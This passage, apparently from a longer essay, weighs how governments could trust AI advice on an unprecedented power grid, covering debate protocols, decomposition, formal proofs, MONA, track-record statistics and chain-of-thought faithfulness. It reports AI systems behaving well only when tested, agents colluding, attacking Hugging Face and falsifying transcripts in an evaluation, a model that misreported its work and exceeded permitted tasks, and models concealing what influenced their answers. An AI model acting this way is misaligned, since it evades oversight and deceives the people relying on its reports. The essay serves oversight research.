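Debate can also fail when a system knows that its opponent's argument contains a flaw but cannot find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. If someone multiplies two very large primes, a quick test shows that the result is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and assert that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which to challenge. If it picks the wrong range, the judge sees it attacking a true statement.

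Such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate. In the grid example, a system could split the claim that the grid is stable into 3,000 smaller claims, each asserting that a particular weather pattern is harmless. Its opponent might have good statistical evidence that some pattern would bring the grid down but be unable to identify which one.

An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), showed how an honest debater could win without simulating the exponential number of steps that the original theory had assumed. This method avoids obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form people could judge. For the grid, they would have to document why every part works under every condition.

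The 2025 protocol instead lets the honest side admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is:

1. One system, the prover, divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

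The prover gains by finding the estimator's errors. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, so a dishonest prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average, whether or not the argument is stable. If training brings both systems to the right kind of equilibrium, in which neither can do noticeably better, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

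An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. But if the grid is safe only when all 3,000 weather patterns are harmless, one false subclaim overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 3,000.

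The number of debates needed before training produces a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of times the argument divides. With six divisions, that is 64 debates if ρ is 2, but a million if ρ is 10. An honest system might therefore fail to win approval for a safe grid because its only argument was too delicate. The harm from this depends on the alternative, as with the cracking dam. The requirement also favours designs with spare protection. If any one of three safeguards can contain a voltage dip, the argument still holds when it is wrong about one of them.

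Other assumptions are harder to meet. The proof assumes that humans judge the final small claims correctly, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions of a given kind, whereas the grid is a single question, possibly unlike any in training. Even the proof was hard to check. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, which three of the paper's authors later found and corrected.

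### How well people judge debates

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a text that the judges could not see, and debate made the judges more accurate. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no benefit when judges could see all the information. Part of the gain in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Kenton's experiment is closer to the grid engineers' situation, because they would have all the documents and still not know whether the grid was stable.

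Newer evidence suggests that debate can correct people who start out wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few would know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

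This is a real improvement, but guessing would have been right half the time, and people who had read a debate were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. No government should approve an irreversible project using a procedure that is wrong in a third of cases. The judges were not experts, though, and could not run tests. A control engineer with a freezer and a spare controller should do better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

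People also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon, relied on fallacies or exploited people's tendency to be swayed by what they read first. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one tactic. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. Only one side used the tactics in each debate, and the effects might have partly cancelled out if both had.

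Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges assess solutions to programming and logic problems with known answers. One system proposed a solution, and a second either agreed with it or criticised it. In three of five pairings of models, the judges reached better verdicts than when they heard only the proposer, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a government could cheaply test both conditions on past grid projects before relying on a debate.

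If the government has only one system, an engineer can question it in rounds. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the guarantee this gives depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. With invented rates of 10 and 5 per cent, a false claim would survive one round at most about 15 per cent of the time, and three independent rounds at most about 0.3 per cent of the time. But an engineer who does not realise that operators keep faults local will overlook this in every round, so her rounds are not independent.

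### Dividing the question into parts

Decomposition means dividing a plan into questions people can judge, so that they don't have to judge the whole plan. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a training method of this kind, called amplification. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it to help with a harder question.

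Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system. Nobody can compare them at a glance, but people can ask what each line would cost, how many passengers would use it and how long their journeys would take. They can break these questions into smaller ones, such as how many people live within ten minutes' walk of a station. Then they can add up the costs and compare them with the benefits.

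The engineers can divide the grid's cost in the same way, but to divide its stability they need a method that accounts for how the controllers affect one another.

An AI system might find an argument that people can check. Suppose it grouped the controllers into 5,000 clusters, and its argument depended on each cluster passing on, in total, at most 90 per cent of any disturbance it receives. Engineers could test each cluster separately. If they all passed, a disturbance would shrink by at least a tenth each time it moved on, and less than a tenth of it would remain after 22 moves. The engineers could then approve a grid they could not have designed, without knowing how the system chose the clusters. When the voltage in the north began to swing in the tenth year, they would also know what to measure.

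Not every good design has such a division, and the system's actual case for the new grid might not take this form. Errors also add up. If an argument needs 100 answers to be right and each independently has a 99 per cent chance, all of them will be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Wentworth objects to the whole approach. He thinks people are bad at delegating because they don't know what to ask for, and that dividing the task into ever smaller parts to delegate repeats the problem at every level.

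### Proofs that a computer can check

With certification, people have to check less of the argument. Engineers write a specification of exactly what the grid must do and a model of the world, which describes the grid and its surroundings in equations. The AI system then supplies a design and a formal proof that the design meets the specification in that model. A simple program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to read it. The proof could therefore run to millions of lines, and it does not matter whether the system that wrote it is honest.

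For the grid, the specification might require the voltage to return to within 5 per cent of normal within ten seconds of any single fault. Unlike a simulation of one night, a proof could cover every night the model allows. Such a proof would settle the kind of claim the engineers find hardest to check, to the extent that the model is accurate.

People remain responsible for the specification because a proof checker can't tell whether they asked for the right thing. A grid can meet the ten-second rule and still take a month to restart after a complete shutdown. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that stating formally what a program should do often takes as much work as writing the program. He also doubts that anyone could formally define the best refrigerator for him, since neither what he says he wants nor what he buys matches his long-term values. A ministry would have similar difficulty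 defining an acceptable risk to a continent. An AI system could draft the specification, but someone would have to judge whether the draft matched what the government meant. Proof checkers also accept empty definitions, as one failed attempt to formalise the unit-distance disproof showed.

A proof about a mathematical model of the grid applies to the real grid only if the grid behaves as modelled. If the model assumes that messages between controllers arrive within a fifth of a second, the proof no longer applies once a security update delays them further. If the model leaves out how controllers behave in extreme cold, the grid may fail in winter even if the proof is correct. People have to find such gaps by measuring equipment and running tests in pilot regions.

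A certificate at least lists its assumptions, so the engineers would know to monitor the message delays. A government could also certify only part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for those that depend on uncertain evidence. For the grid, a proof could cover the stability of the equations, and a debate could cover whether they describe a cold night correctly.

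### Rewarding only the steps people can foresee

People can use debate, decomposition and certification to examine an existing plan. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is a training method that changes how the system learns to plan.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of steps and is rewarded for the outcome. It may learn that an odd early step leads to a high reward later, even if nobody can see why. The step might be brilliant, or it might exploit a fault in the scoring. A system that advised on 200 projects might learn to favour designs that need its own software, if that made its later results look better.

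Under MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful she expects it to be for the whole plan, and later results do not change the score. The system therefore learns only to take the step she would endorse now, and has no incentive to set up a later outcome she would not have approved. It could still mislead her within a single step, for example with a convincing but false cost estimate, so she has to judge each step well.

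The drawback of MONA is that the system gives up strategies whose value becomes clear only from the outcome. Suppose an unusual way of dividing the provinces looked pointless at first but later made the whole grid far more stable. A system trained on outcomes in a simulator could discover this, but under MONA it would earn credit for the division only if the engineers could see its purpose. Similarly, the Go masters who first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake might have given it no credit. How much performance a government loses depends on how far ahead its engineers can see. It could recover some of the loss by having an AI system explain the purpose of an odd step, provided the engineers could check the explanation.

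## What a track record can show about a decision without precedent

The AI system beat the federation's engineers on 340 of 400 forecasts, and anyone who wants it to decide about the grid will start from that record. The record is good evidence of how the system would do on the next ordinary project. Its value as evidence about a grid nobody has built depends on how many of the earlier cases were similar enough to that grid to be relevant.

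### How many good decisions would be enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that the new grid would be worth 20 billion euros more than the conventional one, and that a blackout lasting weeks would cost 2,000 billion. If the chance of such a blackout is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 20 billion, which equals the gain. If the chance is higher, the government should refuse.

Suppose the system has made n comparable decisions without a disaster. If each carried a risk p of disaster, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often treat a value of p as implausibly high if it would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. This gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

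| Comparable decisions without disaster | 95 per cent upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

The system would therefore need 299 decisions without a disaster. Its 400 projects would be more than enough if they were comparable and none had ended in disaster, which helps explain why the record looks persuasive. But those projects were forecasts about ordinary grids with people in the control rooms. There are no earlier decisions about continental grids without control rooms, so the record cannot rule out any rate of disaster for them.

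A supporter of the better decider can fairly object that the government should act on its best estimate of the risk, not on the highest rate it can't exclude. One such estimate comes from an eighteenth-century rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of a disaster in the next case at 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one. That chance is 1 per cent after 98 cases. With no cases it is one half, which is implausible for a power grid and comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. The government could start from a more sensible assumption, but it would have no cases to correct that assumption if it were wrong.

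The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has this difficulty with large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take effective protective action. American plants have had none in about 3,840 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's own upper figure is 1 in 10,000. The two differ because of the estimate the NRC started with, and the NRC warns that such results depend heavily on the assessor's initial assumptions.

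The engineers have no record of approving such grids either, and even the conventional design would fail the 95 per cent test. Suppose comparable grids had run for a total of 1,000 years, another invented figure, without a blackout lasting weeks. The upper bound on the risk of one would be 0.3 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent over forty years. So the government can't demand statistical proof for the new design but not for the old one. If it trusts the old one more, that must be partly because engineers know how conventional grids fail and how to restart them.

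### What the parts can tell about the whole

Engineers who follow the reasoning behind a plan can estimate its risk without any record of similar plans. Suppose the plan for the new grid depends on five steps all working. The controllers detect a fault, they isolate it, their messages arrive in time, neighbouring areas take up the load, and the batteries last until someone repairs the fault. If each step has a known failure rate of 0.1 per cent and the steps fail independently, the plan fails with a probability of 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5 per cent. That is half the risk the government can accept.

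Engineers can get this figure without building a continental grid, because each step can have its own track record. Showing that one step fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a controller, engineers could run that many on a test bench.

But the list has to be complete. The five steps account for half of the acceptable 1 per cent, so the plan is too risky if the chance that the engineers overlooked a fatal weakness is more than about 0.5 per cent. In the earlier example, faults stayed local only because human operators stepped in, and nobody had listed that as a step.

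The engineers also need to know whether failures are independent, though this matters less for the five steps than for backups. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, 0.5 per cent, however closely the failures are linked. But suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. If the same cold night disables all three, they fail together once in 100 times, and engineers who assumed independence have underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000.

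### What happened with nuclear reactors

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the yearly frequency of core damage in a reactor. They list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares these estimates with the accidents that have happened.

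The manufacturers of three reactor designs for India claimed accident frequencies between 1 and about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At the highest claimed rate, about 0.01 accidents would be expected in that time. Raju counts eight, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years, and six if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also gives a rate of about one per 1,900, but it uses a broader definition of an accident, counts Fukushima once and includes data to the end of 2021.

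Fukushima shows how such small figures can arise. Raju supposes that each of the site's 13 backup diesel generators had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, exactly 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculation cannot account for this kind of dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it, and therefore gives figures that are too low.

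The comparison is a little unfair to the manufacturers, because all of the accidents happened in older designs. The NRC objects that worldwide averages treat very different plants as interchangeable and ignore what operators changed after each accident. This objection holds up fairly well for the American plants now running. Their risk assessments put the chance of core damage at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year on average. At that rate, the country would have had about a one in six chance of at least one core damage accident so far. It has had one, at Three Mile Island, which is only weak evidence that the assessments are too low.

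The defence is weaker for the manufacturers' much lower figures. Raju finds them almost impossible to reconcile with the record, even if safety improved exponentially over time. Nobody could confirm them by experience either. Demonstrating a rate of 1 accident in 10 million reactor-years would take about 30 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 67,000 years of operation by the 449 reactors running at the end of 2021.

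The assessments have been much better at estimating how often components fail than at identifying everything that could go wrong. According to the NRC, their failure rates for components broadly agree with operating experience. But analysts developed detailed models of fires only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. A French study later found that, in some conditions, a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage at low power or during a shutdown as at full power. The NRC says that analysts usually don't put a number on "unknown unknowns", the dangers they haven't thought of.

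So the grid engineers shouldn't rely heavily on their 0.5 per cent. The list of steps behind it is more useful than the number, because a critic can point to a missing step and the engineers can add it. They could also compare designs, which the NRC considers more reliable than estimating the risk of either, since errors in a shared model tend to cancel out. Comparison helps more when a modified reactor is set against the original than when two grids work on different principles. If the engineers have only an opaque recommendation, they have no list to correct. They could ask the AI system for one and check it, as the third view proposes, but they would still have to notice what was missing.

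### A hundred approvals

At a 1 per cent risk, a single approval breaks even on average. If an authority gave 100 independent approvals at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Average total gains and losses across the 100 approvals would still be equal, at 2,000 billion euros. But a country that has lost 2,000 billion euros may be unable to collect the gains from its other projects, so an authority that expects to make many such decisions needs a stricter risk limit for each one.

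The risks may not be independent if one AI system advises on all 100 grids. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that ruins every grid it recommends. The chance of any disaster is only 1 per cent, but if one happened, all 100 grids would fail. On average that is still one failed grid, as before. After one independent failure, the other countries could send help and check their own grids for the same fault. But if a cold winter exposed the shared flaw everywhere at once, no country would have electricity to spare.

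Human engineers share mistakes too, since many learned from the same textbooks, but a hundred ministries with their own staff are unlikely to share every mistake. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes a similar point about weapons, noting that a military dog that misbehaves does limited damage, whereas a failure in a networked AI system can spread to many machines.

A shared flaw also makes a track record less informative. If the grid system goes wrong only in weather colder than any in the past eight years, all 400 projects gave it the same easy test. They would then be closer to one observation than to 400, and the government would have learned much less than the table above suggests.

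### Looking for precedents elsewhere

The new grid has no precedent, so the government could test the system on old decisions that had none at the time, such as the first large wind farm at sea. Engineers would give it only the information available when the decision was made and compare its advice with what happened. This method, called backtesting, would be a better test than another 400 ordinary projects. But if the system was trained on recent text, that text may include how the projects turned out. Projects that governments refused have no outcomes to compare, and unprecedented decisions are rare. If the system assessed 40 of them without missing a disaster, the upper bound on its rate of missing one would still be about 7 per cent.

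The government could also place the grid in a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble it in some important way. This works well for budgets, where many projects have had similar delays and overruns. For rare disasters, the estimate can depend on which class is chosen. The NRC lists estimates of core damage frequency that different researchers made after Fukushima, ranging from 1 in 10,000 reactor-years for American reactors at inland sites to 20 in 10,000 for one family of boiling-water reactors. The researchers also disagreed about which accidents to count and whether to treat those at Fukushima as independent.

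The new grid could be classed as a power grid, as first-of-a-kind infrastructure or as a large network of automatic controllers. If the disaster rates for those classes were 0.2, 2 and 5 per cent respectively, the government would approve the grid based on the first rate and refuse it based on either of the others. To decide which class is the right comparison, someone would need some understanding of why the new grid might fail.

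Skill in other fields is another possible substitute. If a system had also done well with bridges, railways and chemical plants, its success with grids would seem less likely to depend on methods that work only on grids. The best evidence would be its first attempts in each field, before anyone had trained it on similar cases. Twenty successful first attempts would leave an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate, so they couldn't justify approval on their own. But engineers might learn from them whether the system becomes less confident when a problem is unfamiliar. If it had been equally confident in all 20 fields, including any where it did badly, they would have little reason to rely on its confidence about the new grid.

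### Knowing a system for years

People sometimes trust a colleague's judgement in a new situation because they have worked together for a long time. Wood thinks people could come to trust opaque AI systems in a similar way, and that familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does. He compares users of these systems to handlers of military dogs, who can't see into a dog's mind but learn when it is likely to misbehave. He would therefore involve users from the training stage onwards and encourage them to trick or break the system, so that they learn its limits at first hand.

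Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that experienced people can notice what matters in a situation without being able to state a rule for it, and that they can apply this ability to a machine. "Getting to know" an opaque system means learning what it can do, under what conditions, and which signs suggest it is near its limits.

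This is plausible for a system that people use every day. The engineers who worked with the grid system on 400 projects may well have learned that it struggles with old substations, though they couldn't explain how they know. But a dog handler sees the result of a bad judgement within minutes and can adjust, while the engineers have never seen the system's advice tested on a grid like this one. Wood accepts that people who know a system well also know that "you cannot be sure how it will behave in novel environments". Both papers argue mainly from philosophy and military examples, and neither reports an experiment on whether handlers predict failures better than other people.

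Acquaintance with a system may also go out of date. Wood and Rebera note that developers retrain some systems within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An engineer with eight years' experience of the grid system might be relying on instincts she formed about a version that has since been replaced.

Other things being equal, they would not deploy an opaque system at all, which is more cautious than the comparison with dogs might suggest. They make an exception for someone like a commander under attack, who would otherwise face more decisions than she could handle well. If she understands the system only a little, they advise her to limit where and for how long it operates. The minister has months to consider one decision, so the exception hardly applies to her. If she went ahead anyway, their advice would suggest limiting the system to a small region and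 a fixed period.

### Buying experience in stages

A pilot gives the government some precedents before it has to commit. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and people may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose the government puts the chance of a fatal flaw in the new grid at 2 per cent. Immediate approval would lose 20 billion euros on average, so the government should refuse if it has to choose today. Now suppose a pilot would cost 3 billion, including the delay, and reveal three out of four fatal flaws. If the pilot finds no flaw, the remaining risk is about 0.5 per cent and approval becomes worthwhile. Running the pilot and approving only if it finds no flaw gains about 7 billion on average, so a design may be worth testing even if the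 government should reject it today.

With these figures, the pilot must reveal almost 60 per cent of fatal flaws to be worth running. A region with 50,000 controllers may never show what happens when three million disconnect in the same second. The winters during the pilot may also be mild, and five similar years would not be five independent tests.

Converting the network in stages would help with the problem of size. The government could convert 5 per cent, then 15, then 40, and keep the old control rooms staffed until the largest stage had come through a hard winter. Engineers could deliberately delay messages or disconnect controllers while people stood ready to take over. The government should get the most informative evidence before it takes the step nobody can reverse.

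Keeping the control rooms open costs money, and each completed stage makes it harder for a minister to cancel the project, because she would have to explain why the earlier stages were wasted. The government could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance which results would end the project. Some decisions can't be made in stages. Repairs to the cracked dam described earlier can't wait for a trial on a smaller dam, so the government has to rely on the evidence it has.

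### Whether good behaviour in tests continues

The calculations so far assume that the system will keep behaving as it did during testing. That assumption is probably reasonable for a model that only forecasts costs, but it is less safe for a general-purpose system that can detect when it is being tested, as leading models often could in the research Rost cites.

Clean test results are stronger evidence of alignment when the tests differ from one another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the grid system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system would recognise a test 80 per cent of the time and behave well, but otherwise reveal its misalignment. If its chance of recognising each test is independent of the others, ten clean tests reduce the probability of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If whatever helps it recognise one test also helps it recognise the rest,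 ten clean tests reduce the probability only to about 8 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it further.

In July 2026, AI agents that knew they were in an evaluation tried to defeat it. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the attack was much larger than people had believed.

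METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They had also falsified, on a small scale, parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The investigators had limited time and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, so the figures are approximate. A hacking test also gives agents more opportunities to break rules than a grid assessment does. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the main message board.

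Even so, the incident matters to anyone planning to use AI systems as checks on one another. The agents included several different models, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. A government that asked five systems to review the grid separately would be counting on them not to cooperate. It would also need records of their work that the systems could not alter.

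A good record may not carry over to the next version of a system. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. An authority that looked only at the model's results might have concluded that it had improved in every respect.

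OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the release. Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence of a problem, whether or not the system detects that it is being tested. A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, especially for irreversible decisions, because a misaligned system would have good reason to behave well until the old control rooms had closed.

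## Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

Clean test results can't establish how the system will behave once the old control rooms have closed, so the minister may want to read its reasoning instead. A language model can write out its steps before it answers and a justification afterwards. Both may be fluent and factually accurate without giving the real reasons for the recommendation.

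Suppose someone left a draft press release among the grid system's files, announcing that the government would build the new grid. The system infers that its client wants approval, so it recommends building the grid. Its rationale discusses costs, line loads and fault isolation, and the engineers carefully check and confirm every point. But the system made its recommendation because of the press release, which nobody reviewed.

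If an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones, all three views have a problem. People who want to keep the decision with those who can follow the reasons might be relying on the wrong reasons. People who would give the decision to whoever decides better don't need reasons to trust a system, but they would want to know if it had built its record by guessing what its clients wanted, and its written reasoning is one of the few places where that might show. People who would decide on checkable arguments are affected least, but they still have to consider what an argument leaves out.

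### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

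In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it.

Young repeated the test on twelve models with published weights, most of them newer than the models tested first. Hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was about 70 per cent overall. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful than smaller ones.

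DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, almost twice its earlier rate, but this is not evidence of steady progress. Young suggests that the score was higher because his hints were more explicit and his criteria broader, and that the model may also have changed. When he classified the same replies by another automatic method, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent and one model moved from seventh place to first. The tests show that models often omit what influenced their answers, but the government could not apply a rate from these tests to the grid system.

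Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion. When the hint was that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation, the figure was 35.5 per cent. This is a problem for a ministry because its AI system is unlikely to come across a stolen answer key, but its input will often include a senior person's opinion and its own earlier advice.

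Which text the ministry receives also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the working a model writes before it answers with the answer that users see. Among 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer, 55.4 per cent mentioned the hint in the working but not in the final answer. Another 11.8 per cent mentioned it in neither. The count relies on keywords, so a mention may not amount to admitting that the hint changed the answer. Even so, a ministry that bought only the finished reports would miss nearly two-thirds of the mentions in the working.

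### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A model computes many things at once, and any written account must leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent for one model and type of hint. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

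They also asked three small models the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of acknowledging it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had a chance below 50 per cent. When the hint was in the formatting or in a data label, extra attempts made little difference.

An omission does not prove the rest of the reasoning false, but even if the system had left out the press release only for brevity, the engineers would still not know about it. The experiment suggests an easy precaution. The engineers could ask for the rationale 16 times and list every consideration that appears in any version. If the government's wishes came up in two of the 16, someone would know to look into them. This would not reveal an influence that the system never mentions.

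### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two main processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other determined that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to add through training that strengthened whatever gave the right result, and it had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. It may not have been hiding anything, since nothing in that training made its explanation match the way it added.

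The false account does no harm in this example, because the schoolbook method does justify the answer 95. In a worse case, the model was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, which it couldn't calculate unaided, and a user said he had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the working changed to fit. Anyone reading the working would have seen a calculation that led to the user's answer, although the model had worked backwards from that answer.

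On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model followed the steps it wrote down, and a wrong suggestion did not change its result. An AI's stated reasons can therefore be its real ones, but readers can't tell from the written steps alone whether the model followed them or worked backwards from an answer.

### People explain themselves badly too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right and gave the quality of the stockings as their reason. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

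Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by picking a cause that seems plausible, without direct access to the actual cause. Claude did something similar when it explained its sum, and their finding gives experimental support to the complaint that critics of AI apply a double standard.

But an engineer's case for the conventional grid doesn't depend much on introspection. Unlike choosing stockings, designing a grid takes months of calculations, drawings and arguments with colleagues. Nobody could do all of that in her head, so most of the reasoning happens on paper or out loud, and an auditor can read the records. Her likely hidden motives are also familiar enough for governments to make rules about them, such as requiring ministers to declare their shares in battery companies. Hint tests have only begun to identify the hidden influences to look for in AI systems.

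### Reasoning that a model has to write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a language model has to write down to complete a task from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. The distinction comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and the model can bring a result from the top back to the bottom only by writing it out and reading it again. As a hypothetical example, if one pass could handle ten dependent steps, the model would have to write out intermediate results at least four times to complete a calculation of fifty such steps.

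Korbak and colleagues infer that on hard enough tasks, the reasoning a model writes out is part of its computation. They add that people can usually understand this reasoning, because models learn to write from human text. A model can add two small numbers or take a professor's word for an answer without writing anything, so the failures described above are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make the same criticism of existing faithfulness tests, which mostly use simple questions and don't separate reasoning the model needs to write out from reasoning it just happens to write.

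The grid assessment is surely a long task, so the working behind it should contain much of the real reasoning about loads, weather and faults. The final choice may be a much shorter step. If two designs score almost equally, a slight preference for the one that runs on the system's own software would decide between them, and that preference needs no long calculation. The working is therefore better evidence of how the system reached its estimates than of why it chose one design over the other.

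Developers already use such working to watch for misbehaviour. Automated monitors flag suspicious lines, such as "Let's hack", which models have sometimes written when about to exploit a flaw. A monitor needs only one such line, but the engineers need the whole argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that come closer to this need. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The grid rationale is legible but has poor coverage, because an engineer given only its points could just as well choose the conventional design.

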